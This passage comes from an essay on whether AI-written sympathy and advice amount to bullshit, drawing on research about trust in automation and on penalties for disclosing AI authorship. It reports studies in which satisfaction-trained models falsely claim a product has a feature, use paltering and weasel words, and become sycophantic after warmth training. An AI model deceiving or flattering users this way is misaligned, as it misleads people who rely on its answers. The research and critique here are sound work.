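The main experiment took place in a simulated online shop. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks an AI assistant which of them has a feature the customer needs. The assistant can see a list of the products' features, but the customer can't. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenes. The list showed that the cheapest product had the feature in one version, showed that it lacked the feature in another, and left this unknown in the third. They then compared models before and after training on ratings that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the share of answers in which one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

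| What the assistant's list showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. Its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 and satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of answers receiving the highest rating after training.

In one scene, the customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant correctly said that two of the three models had one and that the cheaper one cost $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model with no filter type listed, calling it the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement".

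Liang and colleagues say that training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than its knowledge of the truth. This is good evidence of a fault, but the fault isn't always clearly bullshit. When the list didn't show whether the product had the feature, the assistant had no fact to hide and mostly said what would please, much as Frankfurt's orator does. When the list showed that the feature was missing, claiming the product had it looks more like lying. The facts also still affected what the assistant said, which they wouldn't have done if it had ignored them entirely. After training, it claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't, down from 76 points before.

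Liang and colleagues also had another AI model look for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, claims without evidence, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. All four became more common after training, and paltering rose most in the shop, by 57.8%. Paltering also harmed customers' choices more than it had before training, while empty rhetoric had no detectable effect on them. A bereaved family isn't choosing between products, so a measure based on purchases would miss most of what is wrong with offering them empty words.

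In another test, closer to the situation of a hospital or university, the researchers told assistants to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. All four kinds of misleading language became more common. Claims without evidence rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two models the researchers compared before and after training were small, and the larger ones in the other tests are now several generations old. The results show what training for satisfaction can do, but they don't measure how often the systems institutions use today mislead people. If a developer's raters could see the hidden list and penalised false claims, the training would reward something quite different.

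People also agreed little about what counted as misleading. When 1,200 participants judged sample answers, their agreement on the four kinds ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of participants in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of them agreed. So it was reliable on obvious examples, but participants disagreed too much about many others to provide a standard for checking it.

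Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini, which would make both almost indifferent to truth. These figures deserve little weight. They come only from cases with unfavourable facts, such as a fund's high risks, and the "claim" was whether the assistant disclosed the fact. A model that believed what it had been told would hold nearly the same belief every time, and a correlation is not very informative when one of the two quantities hardly varies. The correlations printed beside the scores also don't match them. One is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52 rather than 0.952, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

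### From truth to care

At the Harvard panel, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz called chatbots "the ultimate bullshitters because they don't care about anything". According to the Harvard Gazette, she added that chatbots' supposed empathy is only a simulation and that no one behind the screen cares about the user.

Her remark combines indifference to the truth with indifference to the person addressed, but a speaker can have one without the other. A nurse who tells a frightened patient whatever will calm him may care a great deal about him and very little about whether what she says is true. Frankfurt's orator doesn't care about the truth either, but he cares very much about his reputation. So showing that a model is indifferent to truth is not enough to show that its sympathy is bullshit.

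Frankfurt's essay gives some support for the extension. He began from the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug, which includes misrepresenting one's own "thoughts, feelings, or attitudes", and Pascal's offending remark was about how she felt. But "I am so sorry" offers comfort as well as reporting a feeling, and a theory of true and false statements does little to explain the comfort.

Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, extends Frankfurt's idea to promises, warnings and other things that people do with words. Each has an intention that people normally have in doing it and an attitude that makes it sincere. People who make a promise normally intend the hearer to expect something of them, and the promise is sincere if they mean to do it. If they mean not to, it is insincere, the equivalent of a lie. It is bullshit if they never intended to raise the expectation, or if they have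 no intention either way about keeping the promise. Easwaran's examples include two old roommates who meet in the street and say "let us meet up" as a pleasantry, and people who click "Yes" on a software licence they haven't read.

Easwaran doesn't analyse condolences, but the account extends to them easily. People normally offer condolences to comfort the bereaved by showing that they feel sympathy, and they are sincere if they do feel it. A dean who writes that she is sorry about a death is insincere if she is pleased about it. She is bullshitting if she feels nothing either way, or if she writes only because the university would look bad otherwise.

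On this account, a model's "I am so sorry" is bullshit if no one feels the sympathy it expresses and someone presents it as real. The objection about accuracy has some force for statements of fact but doesn't help here, because sympathy can't be checked against the facts as visiting hours can. If the model feels no sorrow, better training can make the sentence more fitting or tactful, but not sincere. The words can still be sincere as the hospital's if people there are sorry and have chosen to say so in this way.

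Human condolences are not always much better. Frankfurt ended his essay by arguing that people's natures are less stable and harder to know than they suppose, so "sincerity itself is bullshit". A dean who writes that she is heartbroken about students she never met may be exaggerating without realising it. But she can support her words afterwards by finding out what the students need, which a model with nobody behind it can't do.

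### Form letters

Hospitals sent standard letters of condolence long before language models existed, and often nobody felt anything when posting a particular copy. Easwaran's discussion of politeness suggests why few people call these letters bullshit. "How are you doing?" probably became a greeting through people who asked it without wanting to know the answer. Once everyone understood this, the greeting was no longer a pretence, so it was no longer bullshit. Similarly, the family can see that a hospital's printed card is a standard one, and they take it as a courtesy from the institution rather than as evidence that someone thought about them.

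A letter from a language model may have no more feeling behind it than the card, but it can look personal. It can name the ward, mention the husband who visited every day and use different wording for each family, and these details suggest that a person paid attention. If nobody did, the letter misrepresents what the hospital was doing, and Frankfurt thought this kind of misrepresentation was essential to bullshit. The fault lies in the false appearance of attention, so a human clerk who pasted the same details into a template without thinking would commit the same wrong.

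Easwaran discusses the film *Her* (2013), whose main character works for a company that writes heartfelt letters on behalf of its clients. Most people now would feel that such a letter was bullshit if they learned that a loved one had commissioned it or had a chatbot write it. But if everyone involved knew, they might come to see it as similar to singing a Paul McCartney song to a partner, where the singer chose the words and means them but didn't write them. A doctor who picks a model's draft because it expresses what she wants to say is in much the same position, provided she isn't passing the wording off as her own.

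### What this means for an institution's word

People often rely on an institution's word when the person delivering it doesn't care whether it is true. In Easwaran's version of an example from Jennifer Lackey, a teacher named Mrs Smith is incurious and has no opinion about evolution, yet convincingly performs her school's lecture notes. She is bullshitting throughout, but her pupils can learn the truth from her because the people who wrote the notes took care to get them right. Easwaran adds that such work is no longer bullshit if we think of it as done by the people who set the rules.

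A language model can take Mrs Smith's place. If a hospital's staff check a letter that a model writes about a patient's medicines, the family can rely on it as the hospital's word. The model's indifference, if that is the right word, doesn't matter. If nobody checks the letter, it may still be accurate, but the hospital has issued it without trying to make sure it is true.

Promises need more than checking. If a hospital sends a letter telling a family that staff will be there for them, but no member of staff has read it, nobody there has formed an intention to help or not to help. The hospital is like the person who clicked "Yes" on the licence. It can still turn the statement into a real promise by giving someone the job of answering when the family rings.

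Sympathy is the hardest of these to delegate. Mrs Smith's pupils needed only the facts, which were in the notes. A grieving family wants to know that somebody is sorry, and a letter can truthfully tell them so only if somebody is. A hospital can therefore use a model to express its staff's grief if they did grieve for the patient, but it can't truthfully claim grief if it sends the same letter after every death without asking whether anyone knew the patient.

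Frankfurt thought that bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to speak about things they don't know about, and that public life often puts them in this position. For example, a university may feel obliged to respond to every distant tragedy. Writing each message used to take someone about an hour, during which she might notice that she had nothing to say. A language model removes this small obstacle. The whole office can then lose the habit of asking whether its words are true, a danger Frankfurt saw for individuals.

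He also observed that people usually shrug at bullshit but resent lies, perhaps because they take bullshit less personally. But some students at Vanderbilt took it very personally. Unlike empty talk about the Founding Fathers, which doesn't insult the audience, empty sympathy misrepresents how the sender regards the reader. Jackson Davis, who already thought that university statements were empty, reacted with something closer to a shrug.

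## What research on trust in automation measures, and what it leaves out

A family that receives a machine-written letter about a patient's medicines mainly needs the doses to be right. How far they should rely on the system is a practical question that engineers were asking decades before chatbots existed. They started with autopilots and control rooms, where the person in charge has to decide when to leave the machine alone and when to take over.

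Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of this research, opens with examples of people misjudging when to rely on automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and rejecting it when it would help "disuse".

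### Trust as engineers define it

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Baier also made vulnerability central to trust, but Lee and See's definition leaves out the agent's motives, so it covers much of what she called mere reliance. Unlike Baier, Lee and See use "reliance" to mean the behaviour that may follow from trust. An operator may trust an autopilot and still not rely on it, because switching it on takes too long.

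The other founding definition comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. According to *Trust Us*, researchers on trust in AI cite these two definitions more than any others. *Trust Us* connects the two by saying that people weigh the attitude in the first definition against the risk they see before they make themselves vulnerable, as in the second. A patient who thinks a chatbot is usually right might follow its advice about a cold but not about chest pain.

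Mayer and colleagues also list three qualities that make someone trustworthy. Ability is the skill to do the job, integrity is keeping to principles the truster accepts, and benevolence is wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. For machines, Lee and See use three parallel grounds for trust, which Lee developed earlier with Neville Moray. Performance is what the system does and how reliably, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A pilot may trust an autopilot because it has held its course on a hundred flights, because she understands how it does so, or because she knows its makers designed it for this kind of flying.

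### Why matching the average is not enough

The engineers aim for good calibration. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes the ideal as an exact match between trust and capability, with neither misuse nor disuse. But a match on average can hide many mistakes. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and three people use its advice in different ways.

| User | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
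|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Accepts 80 answers, with some skill at spotting errors | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The second user accepts 80% of the advice from an adviser that is right 80% of the time, so her acceptance rate matches its reliability. Yet she accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. Since the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a right answer means choosing the wrong one, so she makes 32 mistakes. The first user makes 20, and the third makes eight.

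If rejecting an answer means asking a pharmacist who is always right, the second user makes 16 mistakes, compared with the first user's 20. But she has to call the pharmacist 20 times, and 16 of those calls are unnecessary.

The first user may know that the adviser is wrong one time in five, but not which time, and sensibly take all its advice. So a researcher can't tell how well calibrated people are just by counting how often they follow a system. Users do better only when they can tell good answers from bad ones. Lee and See use the word resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity for whether it tracks changes in capability from one function or moment to the next. A patient whose trust had both would believe a hospital chatbot about visiting hours but check what it told her about mixing medicines.

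General suspicion may not substitute for this skill. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53% of its failures, while those with a weak tendency detected 19%.

### Whether a conversational manner raises trust

A kind tone can accompany both right and wrong answers. If it makes people accept more of both, they will accept more errors without getting better at spotting them. An experimenter can test this by changing only the tone and keeping the information the same.

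In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar measured how much 477 people trusted an assistant that gave them false information. People trusted a highly conversational version more than a much less conversational one, although it was no more accurate. One of the false claims was that ginger may work better than chemotherapy against cancer, according to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Чем человечнее разговаривает чат-бот, тем легче люди верят его ошибкам* (2026). Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational manner keeps people from thinking of the assistant as a mechanical thing that can't make judgements or detect emotions.

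The researchers also varied whether participants could verify the assistant's claims. Some had no means of checking, some saw only a sign that checking was possible, some had to check, and others could choose. Checking made the false information less credible. But according to NEWSru.co.il, slightly under half of those offered a checking tool used it, so if a hospital added one to its chatbot, many patients might remain as trusting as before.

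The same manner can also help people believe the truth. Ho, Wijaya and Ou (2025), in *Designing chatbots for misinformation correction*, tested a chatbot that corrected false scientific claims. Humanlike cues increased participants' trust in it and made them more willing to share the corrections. Across the two experiments, a humanlike manner raised trust both in a chatbot that spread falsehoods and in one that corrected them. The size of the effect probably depends on the setting, since a friendly tone had only a modest effect on moral trust in Cheng and colleagues' flattery experiments.

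### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Making a model warmer may also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Nature published the final version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The final version defines warmth as the degree to which a model's text leads users to infer good intentions, which is close to the appearance of good will in Baier's sense.

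The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers. The original versions got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task, and all five models became less accurate after the training.

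| Questions | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. The gap widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to about 11 points when they stated a false belief along with the question. In one example, a user who feels low says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right. People who write to a hospital are often sad or frightened, so a drop in accuracy in these conversations is worrying.

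Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and the test, the cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so retraining itself is unlikely to have caused the errors. Warm replies were shorter than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors to 7.0 points. On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the warm models did about as well as before, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one of them. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

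Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to reduce accuracy, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. Hospitals and universities that use a commercial model are more likely to give it such an instruction than to retrain it.

The five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that large developers may use more sophisticated training. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. One possible cause is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn to do both together. If so, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, could help models learn to be warm without softening the truth.

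Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried a similar approach to a related problem. They found that warmth training also made it easier to get models to produce harmful material, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found little change in how often warm models refused harmful requests. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant answered them warmly and calmly. Their results on four models suggest that the choice of conversations causes at least part of the problem. If so, developers may be able to keep the warmth and avoid some of the harm.

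Ibrahim and colleagues counted models' errors, and Liao and Sundar measured trust. Together, their results suggest that making an assistant warmer can raise trust in it while lowering its accuracy. Neither group observed both changes in the same system, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure trust and Liao and Sundar did not retrain a model.

Drawing on research into close relationships, Lee and See say that trust is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of someone's motives than when it rests only on reliable performance. Users who read good motives into a warm chatbot might therefore forgive its errors, as Harold forgave his father in Baier's example from Updike, and so take longer to learn how often it is wrong.

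### Overtrust without warmth

People can trust bad advice even when its tone is no kinder than a doctor's. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the model's answers and put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group, which included any answer that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse.

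About 100 people first tried to tell the doctors' answers from the model's and were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Another 96 people, who did not know where the answers came from, rated the answers' trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Each person saw ten questions with one answer each.

| Answer | Average trust rating | Share of ratings that called it valid |
|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% |
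| Model, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% |

Participants were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' answers. Computer analysis found no significant differences in length, readability or emotional tone between the three groups of answers, so warmth is unlikely to explain the ratings. In a third experiment, participants trusted the model's accurate answers more when told that a doctor had written them, but the same label made no detectable difference to their trust in the inaccurate answers.

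Participants were not clearly wrong to trust the model as much as the doctors. Six other physicians rated both sets of answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors on such forums usually answer voluntarily and may not give their most thorough replies.

Comparing the model's own answers with one another gives better evidence of overtrust. Participants' trust ratings were only 0.2 points lower for answers that physicians doubted than for answers physicians approved, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes than GPT-3, but that alone wouldn't make patients better at recognising the mistakes that remain. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and someone who is really ill might read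 more carefully or accept any confident answer.

### What a calibrated patient can still lose

These methods let researchers show that trust is misplaced without first settling whether a machine has beliefs or feelings. If a hospital makes its chatbot friendlier and patients then trust its advice more, although the advice is no more accurate, the extra trust has no basis in the chatbot's performance. Baier's account has no comparable measurement. The experiments also support the premise that people respond to signs of sincerity and care, at least when deciding whether to believe a factual claim.

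But a patient can judge a system's accuracy perfectly and still have reason to complain. A woman recovering at home might use her hospital's chat assistant to ask about her tablets. She has learned that it is right 95 times in 100 and goes wrong mainly on unusual combinations, so she rings the pharmacist about those. She is neither misusing nor disusing the assistant. Every morning, though, it also tells her, falsely, that the ward team has been thinking about her.

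If she believes this, the hospital has deceived her about something she cares about, even if she never takes a wrong tablet. Even if she doesn't believe it, the hospital has tried to win her over with a pretence. If she is fooled, an engineer could fairly call her belief another case of poor calibration, this time about the ward team. But researchers would then have to compare her belief with what the staff are doing, which they can't learn from the assistant's accuracy about tablets.

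A patient may know exactly when to believe a hospital's chat assistant without knowing whether the hospital listens to complaints or bought the assistant to avoid hiring nurses. Lee and See cite research by Tan and Tan which found that trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether it seemed to support its employees and treat them fairly. The argument for machines that are merely reliable doesn't address trust in the institution either, because a careless institution can use a reliable tool.

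The early research mostly studied operators, such as pilots, who know they are using a machine and can usually switch it off. Someone who receives a condolence letter may not know that a machine was involved. Misuse and disuse are mistakes by the person using the system, so the terms draw attention away from whoever installed it. Parasuraman and Riley partly corrected this with the term automation abuse, for when designers automate a task, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it affects human performance. They warned that such abuse can lead operators into misuse and disuse. This makes the hospital partly responsible for how well people work with the system, but not for whether it simulates care.

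### Whether "purpose" and "benevolence" cover good will

A defender of the tradition can answer that it never left out good will. Mayer and colleagues include benevolence among their three qualities and define it as a wish to do good beyond any profit motive, which is very close to what Baier meant. Lee and See explicitly connect purpose with benevolence and with the perception that the trusted party is well disposed towards the truster.

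This answer works well for people but less well for machines, because Lee and See treat the purpose of automation as a question about design. They ask whether people are using the system as its designers intended, and whether operators know that intention. A letter-writing system that a hospital openly buys to reduce complaints would therefore do well by this standard, as it would on Kelp and Simion's function account, even if no one showed concern for the bereaved.

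Mayer and colleagues' idea of benevolence is more useful when applied to the hospital than to its software. A hospital may want to do its patients good apart from the income they bring, even if the software has no motives. This is difficult to measure, however. A questionnaire can record how benevolent patients believe a hospital to be, but not whether they are right. To measure how well their trust is calibrated, researchers would also need evidence of how the hospital behaves. They could compare patients' ratings of how caring a ward is with how quickly its nurses answer the call bell at night, and then see whether a warmer chat assistant raises the ratings without changing the response times.

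## What happens when people learn that caring words came from a machine

Researchers can rarely find out whether a hospital's staff care about a patient, but they can control what readers are told about who wrote a message. This allows a rough trial of Baier's expressibility test, which is whether trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. Experimenters can show everyone the same caring message, tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did, and see whether the second group thinks less of it.

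These experiments are a rough trial of Baier's test because she was thinking of relationships that last for years, while most of the experiments involve a single message from a stranger. Labels also reveal only the source of the words. A full test would require telling readers that the sender had counted on their not knowing it.

### Koko

Koko is an online service where people describe their troubles and other users write back. In a brief, informal early experiment, it let those helpers ask a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft a reply, which they could edit, send or reject, as Gizmodo explained. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the results on Twitter in January 2023. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* quotes him as writing that people rated the AI-assisted replies "significantly higher" than purely human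 ones, but that once they learned where the messages came from, "it didn't work". He wrote that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty", and thought this was because a machine has no experience of life, so its "I understand" sounds inauthentic.

Morris's thread drew more than eight million views and a lot of anger, mostly from people on Twitter who had never used Koko. The thread is thin evidence. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that he had no official data to share. It's also unclear what the recipients knew. The same story says they saw a notice that the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", with no explanation of what the bot did, but Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that Koko did not tell users about the bot at first. If the notice was there all along, some of the high ratings may have come from people who read it without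 taking it in.

### The same reply under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. The researchers told some of them that another participant was writing it and others that an AI was, but a language model wrote every reply. People who believed that a person had answered them found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading it.

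The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. It appeared with both long and short replies, and across different waiting times and models. Some participants in the "human" group believed that AI had helped with their reply, though nobody had suggested this, and they rated the reply lower. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

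Psychologists often report such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. In Rubin and colleagues' first study, *d* was 0.34. At that size, a random rating from the group who thought a person had written to them would be higher than a random rating from the AI group about 60% of the time. The effect is real but modest, and many people who knew an AI had written their reply rated it higher than some who thought a person had.

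A Stanford doctoral student repeated that first study in late 2025 with a newer model. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, analysed responses from 272 people and found a slightly larger gap (*d* = 0.47). The label clearly lowered ratings of how much the writer cared and shared the participant's feelings, but it had no clear effect on ratings of how well the writer understood. The effect of suspicion did not replicate. The trend ran in the same direction, but in a sample this small it could easily have been chance. The label lowered empathy ratings only a little, and both groups' averages were above eight out of ten.

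*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat made people feel more heard than replies from other people did, and were better at identifying their emotions. But people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that these two effects cancelled out when the labels were truthful, so people felt equally heard by AI and human replies.

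That balance probably arises because the machine's advantage in wording is about as large as the penalty. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 19 results in which readers rated AI text as more empathic than human text, by about 0.54 on a scale similar to *d*. A hospital that used a model openly might therefore lose roughly what it had gained from the better wording.

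Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) got a weaker result in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, choosing the ones that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no statistically significant effect on any rating. But the researchers had to exclude three in ten participants because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions afterwards.

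In the second experiment, with 500 people, Festor and his colleagues repeated the label on every page next to an emoji. This time readers rated advice labelled as AI lower for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of five) and for seeming to share the friend's emotions (3.08 against 3.41). They also rated whether the author seemed motivated to engage empathetically with the friend, which is the measure closest to Baier's good will. That rating fell too, but the drop narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

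The abstract calls the evidence for a bias against AI "limited", which understates these results. Even in the first experiment, all eight averages under the AI label were lower than the matching averages under the human label, which looks more like a small effect than no effect. It may be small because the participants were reading advice meant for somebody else. The participants in Rubin and colleagues' study had just described their own troubles, so they had more reason to care who was answering.

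### When a person sends the machine's words

In most of these experiments, the AI was presented as the one offering comfort. The Vanderbilt deans instead put their own names to ChatGPT's words, and hospitals that use drafting tools do the same, so readers can judge a person as well as a text.

People seem to think less of a message when they believe AI helped write it, even if a human was also involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) labelled the same medical advice as coming from a human, from an AI, or from a human with AI. Readers rated the AI's advice as less empathic and less reliable than the human's, and they rated the joint advice lower by almost the same amount. The labels didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

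The largest set of experiments on senders is Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, those who admitted using AI always lost trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives figures for some of these losses. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it, didn't prevent the loss. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

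Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. This finding comes closest to Baier's test. A sender who admits to using AI tells readers only about the source. When a colleague or a detector reveals it, readers also learn that the sender hadn't told them. Baier would predict this extra loss if people resent having the source kept from them.

Schilke and Reimann blame the penalty on a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone is acting properly for their role. They examined this explanation in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who had concerns explained them in writing. Some said that using ChatGPT this way wasn't common practice, others that she was "taking the easy route", and others that it seemed insincere. ChatGPT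 scored the answers, and the researchers reviewed its scores. Because the questions more or less prompted these complaints, the answers show what people mean when they object but not how many would object unprompted.

In the experiment that followed, 94 people read a letter of dismissal from a warehouse's managing director. The half who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less (*d* = 0.46). They also thought that his way of working was less typical and that he was less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann believe the first judgement leads to the other two, because something unusual catches people's attention and makes them wonder about effort and sincerity. Their data fit that order but can't prove it, because they measured the three judgements without varying them separately.

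If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI drafting becomes normal, because it will no longer stand out to readers. Baier's worry about her own test applies here, since the managing director could pass it in ten years while being just as careless as he is now.

### Readers who suspect nothing

All these penalties depend on readers knowing or suspecting that AI was involved. Two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, with about 1,300 Americans in total, suggest that readers usually don't suspect it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports the first, run with 647 people in November 2024. Each person read an email from someone called Alex: a thank-you note from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a job applicant's cover letter, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all of them. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email word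 by word, a second that Alex had generated it with AI and changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about how the email was written, as is normal with email.

Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness. On the combined scale, zero is the average across all participants and one unit is roughly the spread of a single rating.

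| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

Participants liked Alex much less when they learned that his words came from a machine. One wrote of being "very upset and hurt" that he hadn't taken the time to say thank you himself. But participants who didn't know where the words came from liked him just as much as those who believed he had written every word.

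Zhu and Molnar use a simple model to work out how suspicious readers were. If a reader thinks there is a chance *p* that AI wrote the email, the impression should be a weighted average of the two certain cases:

impression = *p* × (−0.94) + (1 − *p*) × 0.39

For readers who knew the message could have come from a person or an AI, the impression was 0.13, which makes *p* about one in five. For readers who knew nothing, the same calculation puts *p* slightly below zero, so they showed no sign of suspicion. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

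The second experiment, seven months later, used 654 people and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the result was the same. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else, which Molnar said surprised the researchers most.

People do know in general that others use these tools. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research by Zoe Purcell and colleagues from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widespread. Americans in that research put the likelihood that other people would use AI communication tools at 71 out of 100, and their own at 40. But this general belief doesn't seem to come to mind when a particular email arrives. Zhu and Molnar suggest this is because wrongly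 accusing a friend is more embarrassing than being naive, and because it is more pleasant to believe that people meant what they wrote.

The experiments support only part of the fourth premise of the argument about institutions, which is that signs of sincerity lose credit once people know or suspect that machines produce them. The evidence is good that knowing has this effect. But if suspicion had already spread, the people who knew nothing should have rated Alex lower, and they didn't. Of the two outcomes in the signalling model, the results fit the one where readers fail to adjust.

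Rubin and colleagues did find some spontaneous suspicion, but their participants were in a study where a stranger was supposed to write a sympathetic reply in 60 seconds, which is odder than getting an email from a friend. Suspicion may also be common in particular places. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers now look so hard for AI that they can become paranoid. At Peabody, students began to doubt other messages after the small print had given them the idea. None of Zhu and Molnar's messages came from an institution, so readers might be warier of a letter from a dean than of a text from a friend.

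The same results strengthen the case that people are being deceived. Readers think well of the sender of an unlabelled message, but much less well once they know how the sender produced it. A sender who doesn't tell them therefore benefits from their ignorance. In the second experiment, readers who weren't told how the message was written credited the sender with as much mental effort as readers who believed a human had written it did. That assumption is false when AI wrote the whole message.

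This doesn't mean they were wrong about the sender's feelings. Alex may be truly grateful and bad at writing thank-you notes. The Conversation's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* argues that people should disclose AI use in non-trivial messages because readers use a message to judge the sender's state of mind. That seems right for condolences, where the reader mostly wants to know the sender's state of mind, but disclosure matters much less for a note about parking.

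### What the penalty measures

The size of the penalty varies a good deal between studies. The last column of this table converts each *d* into the chance that a random rating without the AI label is higher than a random rating with it. These figures are approximate because they assume that ratings follow a bell curve.

| Study | What people judged | *d* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Shared emotion in advice to someone else | 0.21 | 56% |
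| Reis, Reis and Kunde | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 | 58% |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to their own story | 0.34 | 60% |
| Schilke and Reimann, 2026 | Trust in a manager | 0.46 | 63% |
| Zhao | Empathy of a reply to their own story | 0.47 | 63% |
| Zhu and Molnar, first experiment | Character of the sender | 1.69 | 88% |

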